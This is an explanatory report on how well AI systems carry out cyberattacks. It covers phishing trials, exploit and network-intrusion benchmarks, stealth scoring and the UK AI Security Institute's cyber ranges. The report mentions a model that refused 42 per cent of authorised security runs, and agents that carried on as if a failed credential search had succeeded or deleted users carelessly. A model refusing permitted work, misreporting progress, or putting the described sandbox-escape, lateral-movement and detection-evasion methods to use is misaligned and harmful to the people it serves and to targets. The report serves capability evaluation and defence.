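After clicking a link in a phishing email, the target must still open a file that exploits an unpatched flaw or type in a password that is enough to log in. Heiding and colleagues did not measure these steps. To estimate profits, they used the rate at which clicks on legitimate advertisements lead to a sale, which ranges from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent by industry. With a click rate of 54 per cent, a thousand emails would produce between 3 and 43 paying victims. At American wages, the fully automated method loses $11 an hour at the low end and earns $310 an hour at the high end. The paper's claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on these advertising rates.

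A few experiments have tested whether people go beyond clicking a link and hand over information. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test on about 9,000 university employees with emails that exploited trust between colleagues. The AI-written emails worked at least as well as those by the university's communications staff, and some recipients entered data. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI system telephoned volunteers, and 77 per cent of those who had received no warning about the risks disclosed sensitive information. Handing over information is much closer to a break-in than clicking a link, but an attacker would still have to use the information before someone noticed, and a second login check could stop her.

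### Why these tests are rare

An agent can attack the same practice server repeatedly, but a person who has fallen for a test email and read the explanation can't be tested again under the same conditions. No flag shows whether a deception would have led to a break-in. Researchers also have to guess why people clicked. In the German trial, only 19 of the 498 employees who clicked completed the questionnaire. Recruiting people takes so long that the models are old by the time the results appear. The 2026 journal version of the first trial still describes emails written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

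Consent is harder still, because someone who has agreed to receive a phishing email will look out for it. Some studies ask people to judge emails instead of trying to deceive them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails seemed, because phishing the targets themselves raised ethical concerns. But people read emails more carefully in a study than in their own inbox, so their ratings are weak evidence of what they would click.

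Other teams deceive volunteers and tell them afterwards. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an ethics board let researchers hide from volunteers that one of their chat partners was an AI. It set four conditions:

- The risk had to be no greater than in everyday online messaging.
- Telling people beforehand would have made the experiment worthless.
- No method without deception was feasible.
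- Participants had to learn the truth immediately afterwards and be able to delete their data.

The team also screened volunteers for severe distress, banned links and contact outside the chat, read the conversations twice a day and set rules for stopping.

The German employees did not consent and could not withdraw. Their university has no American-style ethics board, so the team obtained approval from data protection officers, the administration and the elected staff council. The team justified the study by citing the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research published by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2012. It argued that the study added little risk because staff would have received generic phishing emails in their training anyway. Researchers read every email before sending it and removed four.

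Letting employees withdraw their results conflicted with keeping them anonymous, because the team would have had to know who clicked to delete one person's result. An employer with that knowledge could punish people. Czybik and colleagues chose anonymity and call their design one possible compromise, not a template.

These choices affect the results as well as the participants. The employees had instructions to delete suspicious emails, while the volunteers in the 2024 trial expected marketing emails from people they did not know. This may explain part of the gap between the employees' click rate of 10 per cent and the volunteers' rate of 54 per cent, so the two rates are not good evidence of a trend.

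### Scale and persuasiveness

AI could help the intruder send more emails or make each one more convincing. The German trial supports the first possibility more strongly. An AI-personalised email cost about 3 cents, or 29 cents per click. The researcher needed seven minutes per email, which comes to $4 at the American average wage that Heiding and colleagues use, or about $17 per click. People clicked on the researcher's emails more than twice as often, but each click still cost nearly 60 times as much.

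Persuasiveness matters less when the intruder can email more people. If she writes to all forty people in the accounting office and each decides independently, generic emails with a 5.9 per cent click rate give her a 91 per cent chance of at least one click. AI personalisation raises that to 99 per cent. If she needs the bookkeeper in particular to click, AI personalisation raises her chance from 5.9 to 10.4 per cent. Writing the email herself raises it to 24 per cent, if she matches the researcher's skill.

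Humans may not keep their lead over AI systems. Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a brief trial with consenting people. No one has repeated their comparison with a leading 2026 model.

The strongest evidence that AI makes deception more persuasive comes from longer conversations. Romance scammers spend weeks winning a victim's trust before they ask for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 22 volunteers texted with two partners for a week, one human and one AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46 per cent) installed it for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human. The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI.

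The difference between ten and four is small in absolute terms, and the partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so practised scammers might have done better. The volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80 per cent of all their messages, and one praised it as a very good listener. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from giving more attention than a person with other work could. If so, the capacity that helps it persuade one victim also lets it attend closely to thousands. However, people inside the scam industry told the researchers that forced labour was cheaper than paying for access to the models.

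## Can AI systems find vulnerabilities and write working exploits?

Once the bookkeeper opens the intruder's document, the attack depends on a flaw in his document reader and an exploit that works on his computer. A headline about AI "hacking" a program may refer to any of four achievements. The first is finding a flaw, for example by noticing that the reader never checks the length of a certain field. The second is triggering the flaw with a document that makes the reader misbehave, usually by crashing. The third is making the reader run the intruder's code instead of just crashing, which takes much more skill. The fourth is doing so on a computer with its normal protections on, which takes more skill still.

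Two protections come up often in the tests. Memory randomisation loads a program at unpredictable addresses, so an exploit cannot rely on knowing where anything is. A sandbox confines a program, so code that takes it over cannot easily reach the rest of the machine. An intruder gains nothing by only crashing the bookkeeper's document reader. To get into an up-to-date office computer, the intruder needs an exploit that also defeats these protections.

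### Which benchmark measures what

Benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test tasks, differ in which of these achievements they measure. Cybench has 40 competition tasks with flaws planted in fairly small programs. CVE-Bench and BountyBench each have 40 tasks built on real flaws, mostly in web applications, and BountyBench scores finding, exploiting and patching separately. In *CyberGym* (2025), agents only have to trigger a flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can go from triggering a flaw to gaining control, and *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests the same thing with every protection on. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds networks of several machines and a few targets behind firewalls. In *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents search Android apps for flaws that nobody has described to them.

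The table gives the best score at each benchmark's release and a recent score. The recent CyberGym score comes from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and the recent ExploitGym and ExploitBench scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. MobileCybench has two scores because it covers two kinds of attacker.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Best score at release | Recent score |
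|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws in 188 software projects | Description and source code | Triggering the flaw | About 20% (June 2025) | 85.6% (June 2026) |
| ExploitGym | 898 past flaws in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel | Description, source code and an input that triggers the flaw | Running code without permission | 17.5% (May 2026) | 42.4% (September 2026) |
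| ExploitBench | 41 past flaws in a browser engine | Description, source code and the patch | Running code with protections on | 44% (May 2026) | 100% (September 2026) |
| MobileCybench | 13 current Android apps | The app, with or without source code | Breaking one of the app's security rules | 53.8% and 16.7% (September 2026) | – |

### Triggering a known flaw

*CyberGym* gives the agent a description of each vulnerability that greatly narrows the search, but the agent still has to find the faulty code and work out what input would trigger it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 51 per cent of tasks with one attempt each, and Claude Mythos Preview on 83 per cent. By June 2026 the three models that Neowin compares were within four percentage points of one another, so the benchmark is now of little use for ranking them.

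The flaws may also be easier to trigger than most, because OSS-Fuzz had already triggered every one of them without understanding the code. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test on 920 real flaws, in which agents must find the flaw, trigger it and write a patch.

### From a crash to control

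In ExploitGym, the agent starts with an input that already triggers the flaw. It has to run code with rights it should not have and prove it by reading a flag that only such code can reach. Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours per task, with the standard protections off and the companies' safety filters disabled. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 in 120 and GPT-5.4 in 54. No other model exploited it in more than 15.

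A model's skill at triggering flaws was a poor predictor of its skill at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67 per cent on CyberGym, not far behind Mythos Preview's 83, but it exploited only 15 flaws in ExploitGym, about a tenth as many as Mythos Preview. It also stopped making progress after half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits when Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours. The models differed most on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and no other model exploited more than one.

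These counts leave out flags that the agents captured through a flaw other than the one in the task, which was true of 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 flags and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby, but sometimes it judged the given flaw unusable and looked for another. Wang and colleagues exclude these cases because they want to compare agents on the same flaw, and because an agent may be recalling a known flaw in an old version of the software. But an intruder can use whichever flaw works, and if all captured flags are counted, Mythos Preview succeeded on 25 per cent of the tasks.

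The rise to 42.4 per cent by September 2026 is partly due to a change in testing. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4 per cent in the original trial and 25.95 per cent in the results Neowin reported a month later. More time, or counting break-ins through unintended flaws, could explain much of that difference. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without a time limit, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3 per cent under the same conditions. Comparing those two models gives a better idea of recent progress than comparing either with the May scores. Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit.

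### What the protections stop

Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with standard protections on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other models had no successes. Some of this drop is probably due to chance, because an agent that solves a task once may fail the second time even if nothing has changed. Still, the protections clearly stop most of these exploits, but not all.

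Lee and Brumley kept the protections on from the start. They tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch, which shows what the developers had to fix. Each model got three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. The next table groups the benchmark's sixteen milestones into five steps and shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each step in at least one run.

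| Step | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Got at memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test had measured only whether the models could trigger the flaws, GPT-5.5 would have scored almost three-quarters as high as Mythos Preview. The difference becomes clear only when the models have to escape the sandbox. Two other results leave the models in the same order. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's agent software instead of their own, and The Decoder reports slightly higher counts from the public leaderboard, 21 for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5.

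Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average, and each flaw it exploited cost roughly $1,400 when failed runs are included. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind, so the model was already cheap by market standards.

Its success rate looks much lower in ExploitGym, where it exploited only 17 of 185 V8 flaws with protections on. But it had only two hours, no patch to read and a single attempt at each setting. Many of the flaws also came from automated crash reports, which are often of little use to an attacker. A score with protections on therefore needs nearly as much explanation as a score with them off.

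By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, tested without its production safeguards, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, exploiting all 41 flaws to run its own code. OpenAI worried that these flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra scored 39 per cent on the new set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent, or 11.5 per cent with looser limits, down from 78.5 per cent on the old set.

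Memorisation of the old flaws could explain some of this fall. The choice of new flaws could too, because OpenAI warns that some of the 20 may not be exploitable. The 39 per cent figure is more useful to an office deciding how fast to patch. It comes from recent flaws in a heavily protected browser, although OpenAI built and ran the test.

These results mean that Liu and colleagues' October 2025 conclusion, that AI models did not yet pose a general threat as attackers, no longer holds. The team tested seven models on 32 tasks, and the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Three of the tasks placed a vulnerable website behind a firewall that filters incoming requests, and no model got past a firewall in five attempts. Models from 2026 have defeated protections that are at least as well regarded. It is less clear whether they can get past a website's firewall, because ExploitGym and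 ExploitBench test defences inside a computer, such as a browser's sandbox, and skill at defeating those may not carry over.

### Searching without a description

Most of these tests use n-days (publicly known flaws) and give the agent a description, a triggering input or a patch. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang tested a GPT-4 agent on fifteen such flaws, with and without their public descriptions. The agent exploited thirteen (87 per cent) with the description, but only one (7 per cent) when it had to find the flaw itself.

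That is no longer true of the best models. In MobileCybench, the agents get no description. Zhang and colleagues wrote 495 automatic checks, called probes, for 13 actively maintained Android apps. After an attack, each probe tests whether a security rule still holds, such as the rule that one user cannot read another's files. Because a probe tests a rule rather than looking for a particular flaw, it can detect attacks that use flaws nobody knew about when the probe was written.

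The agents had two hours per run and two runs per task. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, broke a rule in 7 of the 13 apps when it attacked through a malicious app on the victim's phone. All five agents succeeded against the same 2 of 12 apps when they attacked from outside with an ordinary user account. In a home-automation app, one agent found a way to fake the phone's location, which could make the system unlock the front door.

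Access to the source code raised the agents' success rate only slightly. Across all agents and both kinds of attack, the rate was 28.8 per cent with only the app, in the scrambled form that users download, and 32.8 per cent with the source code as well. The agents found 17 different flaws with the source code and 12 without it. Keeping code private may therefore protect an app less than its owners hope, at least against flaws this easy to find.

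Comparing the 7 of 13 apps with GPT-4's one in fifteen doesn't measure progress, because an app counts if the agent finds any flaw in it, while GPT-4 had to find a particular one. But the flaws in the apps were real and mostly unknown. Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 that nobody had reported, and the apps' maintainers have confirmed 12 so far. The scores may understate what some models can do. Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in 42 per cent of its runs, even though Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's permission for security work.

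None of the successful attacks with a malicious app crashed its target or set off any of the other general-purpose probes. The targets kept running but did something they should not have done. A benchmark that checks only for crashes would have missed all of these attacks.

Breaking into a hardened browser is much harder than finding a new flaw in a phone app, and the evidence on whether AI systems can do it comes mostly from their developers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it said the models could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target on their own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the next model, Astra, could. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a protected browser and built an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several new flaws in a protected operating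 system to go from an ordinary account to full control. If the account is accurate, Astra managed all four achievements on the same target. A few successes show that the model can carry out such attacks, but not how often it would fail.

*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the previous generation rarely succeeded in tests on current, widely used systems, but that every success was a real compromise. GPT-5.5 had already found the most serious of the flaws.

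N-days, which are known vulnerabilities that already have a patch, still take most attackers less effort to exploit than zero-days. Models have made them more dangerous because they can write an exploit long before a target such as an accounting office installs the patch. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned a crash into its first working exploit in under an hour and had written eight exploits after about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two. An exploit counted only if it ran outside the sandbox and failed on the patched version of the program.

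### Expert tasks and a real cloud system

AISI's short tasks test other skills along with the four achievements, but the institute has used them on many models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the limit it uses to calculate time horizons.

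Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises a later round, in which the scores were 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Mythos Preview, 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 for Claude Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's score differs by more than four points between the two reports, so the gap of less than three points between it and GPT-5.5 is too small to rank them. Both are well ahead of the other two models.

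AISI has also tried models on a system that it had not designed as a test. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search by AISI engineers for security mistakes in the cloud platform that the institute's researchers use. The engineers worked on a separate copy of the platform with the same defences and no real data. The attacker in the exercise started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

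The agents found a route to other users' work that didn't require those users to click on anything. It took five steps, each relying on the one before. One model found the whole route for less than £150 in tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000. The engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the mistake that made it possible.

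The £150 covers only the model's computation. The engineers also had to build the agent and check what it reported. They gave it a foothold inside the platform, which a real intruder would first have to gain. The exercise is strong evidence about gaining extra rights and moving around inside a cloud system, but it did not test breaking in.

The easiest method for AISI to set up was having a coding agent review the platform's source code, but it took the most staff time. It produced the largest number of "high" and "critical" warnings, and only the most experienced engineers could sort them. Many were less serious than the model rated them, or impossible to exploit because another part of the system already prevented the attack. Agents that had to try their attacks on the running system gave fewer and more reliable results, because attacks that failed there could be ruled out.

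On the platform, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of the agent's cruder behaviour, including its repeated attempts to obtain other users' credentials.

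## Can AI systems spread through a network without being noticed?

Once the exploit has run, the intruder controls one computer at the accounting office, with the bookkeeper's rights on it. To reach the tax files, she needs an account with more rights and a way onto the server that holds the files. Meanwhile, she has to stay able to send commands to the computers she controls (command and control) and keep her access when someone restarts a computer or changes a password (persistence). Then she has to copy the files out. Any of these steps may alert the firm that looks after the office's computers.

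Most tests of these stages use a Windows network run with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. It groups machines and accounts into domains, and an intruder with a domain administrator's account controls the whole domain. Testers usually place the agent inside the network from the start, which security professionals call an assumed breach. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) justify this on the usual grounds that an attacker will get in eventually, so testers can concentrate on what happens next. The results therefore don't show how often an attacker would get in.

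### Why a network is harder than a single machine

In an exploitation task, nearly everything the agent needs is in one program, but in a network, a password from one machine may be useful only on another that the agent discovers an hour later. The agent has to remember the password, realize that it might work there, and choose that route over a dozen others.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' logs with reference solutions to study how their attacks on networks fail. The best existing system gave a model a command line and instructions written with an expert's help. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 per cent of its commands were irrelevant to the attack. It also carried out 6 to 41 per cent of the relevant tasks incorrectly. When an exploit fails on one server, the agent also can't discover whatever lies behind that server.

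Long attacks also clutter the model's working text. After 108 commands in one run, the text had grown to 54,000 tokens, and about a fifth of it was a list of file paths from a single command. Singer and colleagues think this clutter makes it harder for the model to keep to a plan.

Nor can the agent always start again after a mistake. A failed exploit can crash the target, and wrong passwords can lock an account.

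### From one account to a whole domain

Privilege escalation on a single machine is the simplest of these stages to test. *LLMs as Hackers*, by Happe, Kaplan and Cito, introduces a benchmark of Linux machines with security flaws and insecure settings. The agent starts with an ordinary account. The paper compares several set-ups, including one in which the model first draws up a plan.

Attackers may no longer need a leading model for privilege escalation. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites two recent papers on Linux privilege escalation as evidence that small models can be competitive. A small model may run on an attacker's own hardware, where AI companies cannot monitor it or cut it off. Models still differ in how well they perform harder forms of privilege escalation, as ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks showed.

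Happe and Cito ran their network experiment on Game of Active Directory, a public practice network with five Windows servers and three domains. Their agent, Cochise, has a language-model planner that keeps a list of tasks and hands them one at a time to a language-model executor, which writes the commands and reports back. Happe and Cito (2026) describe the design in a replication report with the same title. They tried five model configurations, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and a pairing of OpenAI's o1 as planner with GPT-4o as executor. Each configuration had six runs of up to two hours, and the score was the number of user accounts the agent fully took over.

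The agents took over accounts without human help, in one case by combining two known attacks. A run with o1 and GPT-4o cost about $23. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes a broader benchmark on the same practice network and reports that Cochise tended to pursue dead ends and lose information between its planner and executor.

Newer models do far better. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) ran the agent five times with each of two newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 compromised an average of 38 accounts an hour at $21 an hour. Gemini 3 Flash compromised 16 an hour at $1.75 an hour, or about 11 cents per account. Each model gained control of at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three of its five runs. Happe and colleagues estimate a 16- to 25-fold improvement since the original experiment. The exact factor is uncertain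 because results varied widely between runs and the agent's software had also changed.

Happe and Cito compare the practice network to that of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company, and they warn that it leaves little room to measure further progress. The accounting office may well have such a network, so the result should worry the office more than it worries a bank. But the number of accounts taken over per hour is an odd measure of the danger, because the intruder needs only the account with access to the tax files, and taking over 37 others gives defenders more chances to notice her.

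### Stating goals instead of commands

Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. In 30 of them, the agent has to gain full control of key machines, and in the other 10 it has to steal data. Each system had five 75-minute trials per network. With Claude Sonnet 4, the command-line system obtained at least one key machine or data set in 3 of the 40 networks. Incalmo, the team's own system, did so in 37 with the same model. Its successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15.

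In Incalmo, the model chooses a goal, such as scanning a network, moving to a machine, gaining more rights there, searching for information, or copying data out. Conventional software then carries it out with standard tools and a library of known exploits. Other programs record which machines and passwords the agent has found and work out possible routes. The model only has to decide what to do next, so it can't ruin a good decision by mistyping a command and doesn't have to search thousands of lines of output for an old password.

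The team removed the system's parts one at a time to find out which mattered. When models had to choose from 19 ready-made low-level actions instead of the five goals, all ten models failed on all ten networks tested. Without direct access to the records and suggested routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks out of ten. The choice of model mattered less. With the full system, each model succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks, and even small models did well.

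The 37 successes depended on both the model and the Incalmo software, whose library supplied the exploits. The networks contained only known flaws. The scoring is also generous, because a network counts as a success if the agent obtains one key machine or data set in one of five trials. Incalmo obtained at least one in every trial on 28 networks, but it obtained everything of value on only nine, even with all five trials combined. Sometimes the model stopped after its first success. The three networks where it failed required one scan from outside and another from inside, and the model did not seem to account for possible differences between the results.

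Results for 2026 models suggest that the strongest ones need less help from Incalmo's goals. When Singer and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the commands for all five kinds of task, it failed on all three networks they tried. Cochise works in much the same way, with a language model writing every command, but with 2026 models it took over the whole practice network in three of five runs. That network is much easier, though, because it has five servers that can all reach one another, while MHBench has up to 50 machines in separate parts of a network. Only running MHBench on the 2026 models with and without Incalmo's goals would show how much the goals still help.

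Cochise also keeps Incalmo's separation of planning from execution. In a pilot test on the practice network, a simpler agent without this separation managed some initial exploitation but got no further. Happe and Cito caution that the pilot tested one model at one time, and they expect the need for such software to shrink as models improve. Smaller models still benefit from it, according to earlier work they cite. A poor score for a small model in a simple agent is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could do little with that model.

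### Following a plan and making one

While Incalmo leaves the planning to the model and takes over the commands, *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse. In one mode a human expert supplies the plan, and the model has to write commands that work. The team, working on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, set up two attacks on an Active Directory network. Both require the agent to obtain an administrator's rights, reach another machine and read a protected file there. The ten-step attack involves more movement between machines than the nine-step one. A second copy of the model judges whether the agent has completed each step. With the expert's plan, the best runs got this far:

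| Model | Steps completed in the nine-step attack | Steps completed in the ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | – |

The three models that finished the shorter attack took between 17 and 33 minutes. The table shows the best of several runs, so a typical attempt would do worse. No model finished the longer attack, even when given the plan.

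When the models had to plan for themselves, each wrote its own list of tasks, so the scores are hard to compare. In one run of the nine-step attack, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 tasks. It never obtained the administrator's credentials, but it reached the protected file by another route. In a run with even less guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks but did not reach the file, so a score of 80 per cent does not mean that the attack succeeded.

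The agents had much of their trouble with credentials. One agent searched for them for 29 minutes, using 133,000 tokens, and found none. It then carried on as if it had succeeded, trying an old administrator password that did not work on the next machine. Another agent tried 15 times to obtain the same credentials, using about 260,000 tokens.

Repeated attempts like these have little consequence in a laboratory but could expose a real intruder. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that someone acts on, the risk would be 4 per cent over two attempts and 26 per cent over fifteen. Mamun and colleagues did not measure the real figure and leave detection to future work, but they note that the agents' activity left traces of the kind that standard security products check for.

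### What counts as being noticed

Professional testers distinguish "loud" work from "quiet" work. A routine vulnerability scan is loud because nobody is trying to hide it. In a red-team exercise, testers imitate a real attacker and work quietly because the defenders do not know about the test. None of the network experiments above penalised an agent for being loud.

The most direct way to measure stealth is to run real detection products and record which of the agent's actions trigger alerts. AISI did this on a small scale in its cloud exercise. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) relies on AI judges instead. Its 14 tasks are based on 11 incidents in which agents testing real systems gave themselves away or caused damage. Each task is a small web application with a hidden flag that an agent can reach carefully or carelessly.

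The agent's instructions mention the flag but not stealth. Afterwards, three AI models read the complete log and judge the agent's conduct against written criteria. The criteria cover six areas:

- careless handling of credentials the agent has found
- destructive changes
- behaviour likely to set off defences
- identifying marks left in the target's records
- working notes that end up in reports
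- unnecessary activity

A solved task counts as clean unless at least two judges find a failure, in which case Dawson and Wood call it reckless.

| Model | Runs solved | Runs solved cleanly | Clean share of solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 54% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 53% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 87% | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47% | 40% | 85% |
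| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59% | 36% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 35% | 55% |
| Trinity Large | 41% | 35% | 85% |

Across 771 runs, the agents solved the task cleanly in 43.8 per cent and recklessly in 24.5 per cent. The two models that solved the fewest tasks were also the cleanest when they succeeded, but this may be largely due to which tasks they solved rather than a trade-off between success and stealth. In one task the obvious solution is also the clean one, and every run solved it cleanly. In another, the agents succeeded in 70 per cent of runs but never cleanly. A weak model that solves mainly tasks like the first will look careful. On four of the 14 tasks, no model found a clean solution.

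GPT-5.6 Sol's low score is also hard to interpret, because the model ran with its reasoning turned off so that it would work with the test software.

All three judges agreed on 88 per cent of runs. That shows they apply the criteria consistently, but not that a security team would have noticed the same things. The judges are also among the eight models tested, and no human experts have checked their verdicts.

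StealthBench's criteria also mix concealment with harm. In one task, an agent passed by creating a harmless test user, while another failed by deleting all five existing users. The deletions did far more damage, but a new account can also alert a defender. The benchmark therefore comes closer to measuring whether an agent behaves like a careful professional tester than whether it can stay hidden.

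An intruder would presumably tell the agent to be discreet, which might raise the scores. But Dawson and Wood report that agents in real engagements made such mistakes even when told not to, so instructions may not be enough. The benchmark does not test whether agents stay hidden while moving through a network, because each task involves a single web application. Google DeepMind's operational-security tasks included security software to avoid, but the published scores are for an older model.

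### Keeping access and taking data out

Persistence is the least tested of the late stages. The longest run in these network experiments lasted a little over three hours, and none of the scores depends on whether the agent could return the next day. Real intruders may need to keep access for weeks, despite restarts, updates and changed passwords.

For command and control, the tests mostly use ready-made software. Incalmo includes a service that keeps contact with every machine the agent has taken over. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4 often repeated an exploit to run each command, which becomes less reliable with every machine added to the chain. In *Autonomous Adversary*, the agents had to install an existing remote-control program and keep it connected. Difficulty with this step was one of the three main causes of failure, and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely got past it. These results are some evidence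 of whether a model can use such software, but little evidence of whether it could hide the connection from a defender.

Data theft is the goal in only a quarter of MHBench's networks. One of these imitates the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers entered through web servers with a known flaw, found passwords there and took data from 48 databases. Incalmo copied the data from all 48 in 54 minutes. No defender was watching the outgoing traffic, and the benchmark specified in advance which data counted as valuable. At the accounting office, the intruder's agent would have to pick out the tax files from everything else on the server and get them past any monitoring the office has.

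## Can one AI system carry out the whole chain?

Several AI systems can now take over a small simulated company network by themselves, once testers have put them inside it. The first did so in April 2026. None succeeds every time, and nobody was defending the network. Most of the evidence comes from AISI, which has run successive models through the same two cyber ranges and measured how far each one gets.

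### AISI's two ranges

"The Last Ones" is a network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery in a plant. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

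The table shows results on The Last Ones with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. A checkpoint is a version of a model that its developer saved at a particular point. GPT-5.5's first score is the one Digital Watch reports. The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

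| Model | Result published | Completed attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April–May 2026 | 2 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5, later result | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

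By then four closed models, which people can use only through their developers, had completed the attack. The best results were 6 and 7 out of 10, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* ranks OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

Kimi K3's single success matters despite its low average because its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the model before the end of July. The success came about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

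No AI system completed Cooling Tower until later, although it has far fewer steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones. In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Results for later models are scarce. None of AISI's blog posts from August to late October 2026 has a title announcing a new score on either range. AISI has since tried seven models on a new range and an existing one, in 122 runs described in its account of a safety incident. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card, but the four tests it names measure finding and exploiting flaws, not whole attacks. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best evidence comes from Irregular's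 multi-stage scenarios.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

If each step succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, an agent would complete all 32 steps with probability *p*^32. An agent that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps would complete 19 per cent of its attacks, and one that succeeds at 98 per cent of steps would complete 52 per cent.

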